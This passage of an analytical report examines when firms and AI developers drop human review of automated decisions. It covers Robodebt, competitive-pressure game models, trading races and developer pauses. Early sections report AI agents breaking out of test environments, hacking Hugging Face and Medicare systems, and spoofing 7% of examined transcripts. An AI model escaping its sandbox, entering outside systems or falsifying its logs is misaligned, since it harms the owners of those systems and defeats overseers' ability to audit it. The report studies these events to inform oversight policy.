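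But Robodebt had overseers. Barnoldlaw notes that the Commission's report was damning about two of them, the Information Commissioner's office and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and the tribunal's rulings had not stopped the scheme either. The Commission therefore recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that a system be set up to bring important tribunal cases to senior officials' attention. It also wanted the agency to stop collecting a debt while the recipient disputes it. That rule would have moved part of the cost of delay from recipients to the agency, giving it a reason to check its figures first.

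Auditing an AI agent takes more evidence than a few payslips, and the developer controls most of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates excluded the Medicare break-in in June and probably much of what Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. Axios reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the models had also entered other outside systems.

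OpenAI could also remove material from the investigators' report, although the investigators state that, apart from cases they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their findings are more credible because they disclosed this and because, according to noze, they took no payment. But an outside team that needs the developer's permission can answer only the questions the developer allows.

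Noze reports that 7% of the agent transcripts METR's investigators examined were spoofed, so a reviewer or auditor who trusts an agent's log to show what it did would sometimes be wrong. The risk of spoofing also makes Anthropic's search of its own records less reassuring, though a search of hundreds of millions of records should still find most obvious cases.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether the agents had deceived people. The investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fix would work. METR acknowledges that this needs deep access to the developer's systems and could take weeks or months, so it suggests shorter first investigations to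 establish the basic facts.

Under Australia's plan, the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would test models, and the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks. Developers would then no longer control the scope of testing. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified testers. The same people are in demand at the companies they would be testing. By the calculation above, even a capable tester who ran 10,000 tasks without a break-in could rule out only break-in rates above about one in 3,300. That is 30 times the rate that would wipe out the value of a $20 research task.

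## Whether competition pushes firms to delegate anyway

The agency behind Robodebt had no competitors, so competition didn't push it to stop checking payslips. Most firms do have competitors, and if one lender approves loans in a minute without human review, a lender that takes a day may lose customers even if it makes better decisions. Some researchers argue that this pressure will make firms remove reviewers before the five conditions hold, and will stop them from bringing reviewers back.

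### The argument from rivalry

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines how competition could push firms to delegate. In his scenario, firms start by giving AI agents routine work and checking the results. After months or years with nothing to correct, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the agents vaguer goals, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts. Firms that refuse to delegate this way lose out to competitors that do.

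Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, calls the story speculative. His evidence that competition already erodes safety is about how developers build AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but even the people who build today's models don't fully understand them. This is evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that firms remove reviewers.

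In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, possibly until they can't compete at all. A firm can also copy an AI system cheaply, while training a person takes years. Employers must follow wage and safety laws and pay taxes on labour, and few equivalent rules apply to AI. Firms also have less reason to train people in skills that they expect AI to replace, so fewer people will be able to spot an AI's mistakes. Car lenders had a similar problem in the pandemic, when their software became unreliable and they could not hire underwriters quickly.

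*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), which proposes a method for managing teams that work with AI, describes a similar pressure inside firms. Bara hypothesizes that teams with deadlines resist extra checks most when the AI seems to be working well, and that polished output gets less scrutiny than it needs. The paper has no field data to test either claim.

A record with no corrections is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If reviewers check 1,000 results and correct none, the error rate could still be 0.3%, by the 3/n formula from the customer service example. If each error costs $100,000, the expected loss at that rate is $300 per result.

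### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms make the same kind of decision, and each chooses whether to keep human review. A firm that drops review saves 4 in reviewers' time and delay but loses 5 on average from errors a reviewer would have caught. If its rival still reviews, it also takes 3 in business from the rival, because it is faster or cheaper. The table gives the result for one firm.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
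|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 0 | −3 |
| Firm drops review | +2 | −1 |

If the rival keeps review, the firm earns 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm loses 1 by dropping it too and 3 by keeping it. Dropping review therefore leaves the firm 2 better off whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and each loses 1, although each would have had 0 if both had kept it.

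Now let s be the saving from dropping review, k the firm's own expected loss from doing so, and b the business it takes from a rival that still reviews. In the review rule, s is c + w and k is p × d × K. Against a rival that reviews, the firm compares s − k + b with 0. Against one that doesn't, it compares s − k with −b. The difference is s + b − k in both cases. The firms are worse off together without review only if k is more than s, so rivalry traps them when

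s < k < s + b

In the example, competition changes a firm's decision only if k is between 4 and 7. Below 4, a firm with no rivals would drop review anyway, and above 7, no firm would drop it, however fierce the competition. This condition can be hard to meet. For the software that signs supply contracts, described at the start of this report, review cost $300 per contract and prevented $2,500 of losses. A firm would therefore drop review only if each unreviewed contract also won more than $2,200 of profit from a rival.

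Several changes to the numbers remove the trap.

| Change | s | k | b | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Customers see the errors, and few switch to the firm that makes them | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The firm must compensate the people its errors harm | 4 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| Software takes over part of the checking, so review costs less | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | −0.5 |
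| Any firm that skips review pays a fine of 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | −1 |

The fine makes both firms better off. Both keep review, so neither pays the fine, and each gets 0 instead of −1. If the fine applied to only one firm, that firm would keep review and lose 3 because its rival would drop review. A firm in this trap therefore has a reason to ask for a law, as long as the law covers its competitors.

The example leaves out losses to outsiders. Suppose k is only 2, and each firm's unreviewed errors also cost outsiders 6. Each firm then gains 2 by dropping review, while outsiders lose 12 in total. Rivalry doesn't cause this outcome, and the firms would have no reason to agree to keep review. Robodebt was closer to this case.

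### When accidents are rare

Hendrycks's argument can hold even if managers calculate nothing, because careful firms may run out of money before firms that drop review have an accident. Suppose the expected loss of 5 comes from a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs 5,000. In a year without an accident, a firm that drops review gains 4 + 3 = 7, while its careful rival loses 3. If the rival has reserves of 30, it fails after ten years. There is a 99% chance that the other firm has had no accident by then.

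The same thing would happen if the accident cost 10,000. The expected loss would then be 10, enough for a well-informed firm to keep review, but a firm that ignored the risk would still earn 7 in nearly every year, and investors would probably think it was better run. Competition can therefore lead firms to drop review even outside the range in the two-firm example, provided errors are rare and very costly.

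When errors show up quickly, competition works against delegation. Zillow raised its offers on homes partly to catch up with Opendoor, and the losses put it out of the home-buying business within months.

### What the critics say

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human control but none that slows it down. He says they leave out people who organise, resist and change the rules, so in their account society slides towards disaster without real opposition. Radiologists' angry reaction to AI-only reading and Australia's response to the Medicare break-in are examples of the resistance he has in mind. He argues that resistance makes more outcomes possible, but doesn't try to show that it would be strong enough to prevent disaster.

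*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the same paper, argues that the paper never weighs the pressure to compete against people's interest in keeping control. According to the notes, only a few companies and countries lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The problem would also develop slowly, so people could respond as it appeared. The notes add that handing decisions to an AI that reliably serves people's interests could be an improvement.

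The two-firm example supports the point about repeated dealings, within limits. Suppose each firm keeps review as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other drops it. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 2 once and then loses 1 every year. If it values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, breaking the arrangement is worth

2 − δ / (1 − δ)

which is negative when δ is above two-thirds. Most firms value next year's profits more highly than that, so cooperation could last.

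But cooperation also depends on how quickly the rival notices that a firm has dropped review. If it takes m years, the firm gains 2 in each of those years, and cooperation lasts only if δᵐ is above two-thirds. With δ at 0.9, the rival has to notice within three years. The studies of code review found that outsiders often can't tell whether a person read a decision before it took effect, so a firm could drop review for longer than that without the rival noticing.

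Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a short reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether humans were ever in control. That may be a fair objection to a claim about all of civilisation, but it has less force for a single loan or mammogram, where a particular person did have the power to say no. The other critics also mostly dispute the claim that humanity as a whole loses its influence. Firms could remove reviewers too early even if humanity kept that influence.

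### The race for speed in stock trading

The best-measured race is in stock trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that both follow the S&P 500 index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one price moves, the other soon follows, and the first trader to act on the gap makes a profit. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from a typical gap barely changed. In 2010 Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for data between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders had to keep paying for speed to keep up with their rivals.

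The later study *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts and so show who lost each race. It found about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 share. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms had over 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors roughly 50 cents on every $10,000 traded.

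Rivalry can therefore create one of the five conditions, the need for speed. Firms needed to trade within a hundred-thousandth of a second only once their rivals could. But people were already too slow in 2005, so these figures reflect competition among machines and give little evidence about whether rivalry led firms to remove people. Firms also had a reason to stop reviewing small orders regardless of competition, since each one puts little money at risk.

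Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. A trader whose order arrived a millionth of a second earlier would then usually gain nothing. In the two-firm example, this brings b close to zero for everyone at once, so no trader has to give up speed alone.

### Company mandates and slow adoption

Pressure to use AI also comes from a firm's own managers. The software company that He and colleagues studied cut back human review after its managers demanded more output. The revert rate did not rise, so the firm may have dropped reviews that weren't worth doing. In the trap, by contrast, firms drop reviews they would all prefer to keep.

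If competition were already forcing firms to delegate, AI should be spreading fast and making money for the firms that use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

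Larger companies are moving faster. McKinsey found that, among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Heavy use is also concentrated. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* cites an index from the payments company Ramp, in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of the revenue AI developers get from companies. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says most business customers don't use the newest models at all.

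These figures suggest that b is still small for most firms, because few of their rivals have gained much from AI. That could change quickly in an industry where one firm makes agents profitable. Klarna's decision to recruit people again is also evidence against an unstoppable race to delegate, but only weak evidence, because its assistant kept taking over more work.

Neither survey shows why firms keep or remove reviewers, and a firm can adopt AI and still check everything it produces. A better survey would ask managers who dropped review whether they would bring it back if their competitors had to do the same. Those who said yes would be going without review because of competition, rather than for their own reasons.

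### Pledges and pauses at AI developers

Companies that build AI have been more open about how rivals affect their decisions. They usually have to decide whether to delay a model to make it safer. This differs from reviewing a single decision, but the trade-off has the same structure. A developer that waits bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This evidence fits the two-firm example most closely because the company made its decision to pause depend on its rivals' position.

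Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down later that year. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. These pauses came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the company had already suffered losses of its own and the error was public. Firms in that position have a reason to be careful even when a rival is close behind.

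Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay even though its own policy no longer required it.

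The delay set the company back by less than six weeks of work. Smaller research projects continued and will make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because a broker had published its first recommendation of the shares on the same day and Anthropic had joined a major share index.

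In an open letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want the US government to support tools for slowing down later and don't call for a slowdown now. The letter supports both sides of the argument, because people inside the companies confirm that the pressure exists, and their organising is the sort of resistance that Jedlička says the scenarios ignore.

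### Developers that delegate their own research

AI developers also use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, according to Scientific American. Research output may not have grown as much as the code, since an agent can write long programs that add little.

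In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the figure is not the share of research done without review. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and because models from one company tend to share errors, the ratings may overstate Claude's role. The rise since February is probably real, since the same weakness would have affected both months, but the exact share is uncertain.

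METR's outside estimate that Anthropic's models now improve almost twice as fast as before is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

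By these numbers, a developer would find it hard to stop using AI in its research. If AI is responsible for 80% of the gain in pace, a developer that stopped using it would fall about four months behind in a year when others work at 1.4 times the old pace, and almost ten months behind when they work at twice the old pace. Either gap is at least as large as the few months that usually separate the leading companies.

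Keeping human review slows a developer much less than refusing to use AI. Suppose AI doubles a developer's pace of research, and checking the AI's work reduces that to 1.9 times the old pace (an invented figure). Over a year, the developer would lose about five weeks of progress at the old pace, which it could make up in under three weeks at the new one. Anthropic has just accepted a delay at least twice that long. Rivalry explains why developers use AI for research, but such a small delay shouldn't force them to stop checking its work.

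METR found that people still control the research at Anthropic. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is a limit on what AI can do, so it doesn't show that people will stay involved once AI can make those contributions.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His reason is plausible, and it means that competition also leads developers to withhold the information that would let a rival or a regulator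 see whether they are being careful. In the repeated version of the two-firm example, cooperation depends on that information.

Developers also judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR interprets Anthropic's policy as setting a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that the company has already crossed. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

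### Rules that bind every developer

The two-firm example predicts that firms in the trap will ask for a law that also covers their rivals, and Amodei has asked for one. He says voluntary measures aren't enough and that legislation is the only way to make everyone comply. His proposals include independent testing, a regulator that could block a dangerous model, and evaluators who work inside each company. These evaluators would also help rivals trust one another.

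One proposal would limit delegated research directly by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. It appears in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese edition of the same article, which also reports that OpenAI wants shared safety rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to careless ones. OpenAI proposes a flexible cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but it hasn't said what would happen to a company that broke the cap. Without a penalty, a firm would still gain +2 by breaking it.

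Companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust suits. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal deal to slow AI development, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). They argue that the deal would delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Antitrust law exists because agreements between competitors usually hurt customers, and courts can't easily tell whether competitors have agreed to be careful or to do less for the same money.

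Smaller firms make a related objection. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders' and expects a freeze to let whoever is ahead dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies with the most computing power and money. These firms have an interest in the outcome, but so do the leaders. Each new model costs more to train than the last, so a slowdown could raise the leaders' profits whether or not it made anyone safer. A rule that requires checks is less open to this objection than a freeze, because a smaller firm that passes the checks can still catch up.

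National laws also don't bind foreign rivals. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer of the lending company Credibly, says that pulling back would give an advantage to whoever keeps going. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would gain less from an American slowdown than the present gap suggests, because they would have less to copy. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. These are one analyst's estimates, but by the same reasoning, a careful leader in any race where the followers depend on it loses less business, b, than it appears to.

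### Where the pressure has worked

Firms have dropped review most where their own losses from an error are small. Software teams can revert most bad changes, and about half of agents' code changes are merged without a second person's review. Competition adds to the pressure to skip review there, but the savings alone might have been enough to persuade these teams. Where one error can sink the firm, as with supply contracts worth $100,000 each, a firm would have to be losing a great deal of business to rivals before dropping review was worth the risk.

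The pressure to delegate is stronger when errors go unnoticed, because customers can't punish the firm and rivals can't tell who has stopped checking. Klarna's customers could tell when an answer didn't help, and the company changed course. People harmed by a subtle security hole or a wrong research result may not find out for years, and until then the careless firm looks more efficient than its rivals.

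Whether firms delegate has also depended on whether someone can refuse. American hospitals face heavy pressure to cut costs, but a licensed physician has to sign the report before Medicare will pay, so a hospital can't drop the radiologist just because a competitor wants to. Nobody has that power over a developer's use of AI in its own research. The developer sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, and much of the harm from a mistake could fall on other people. METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run.
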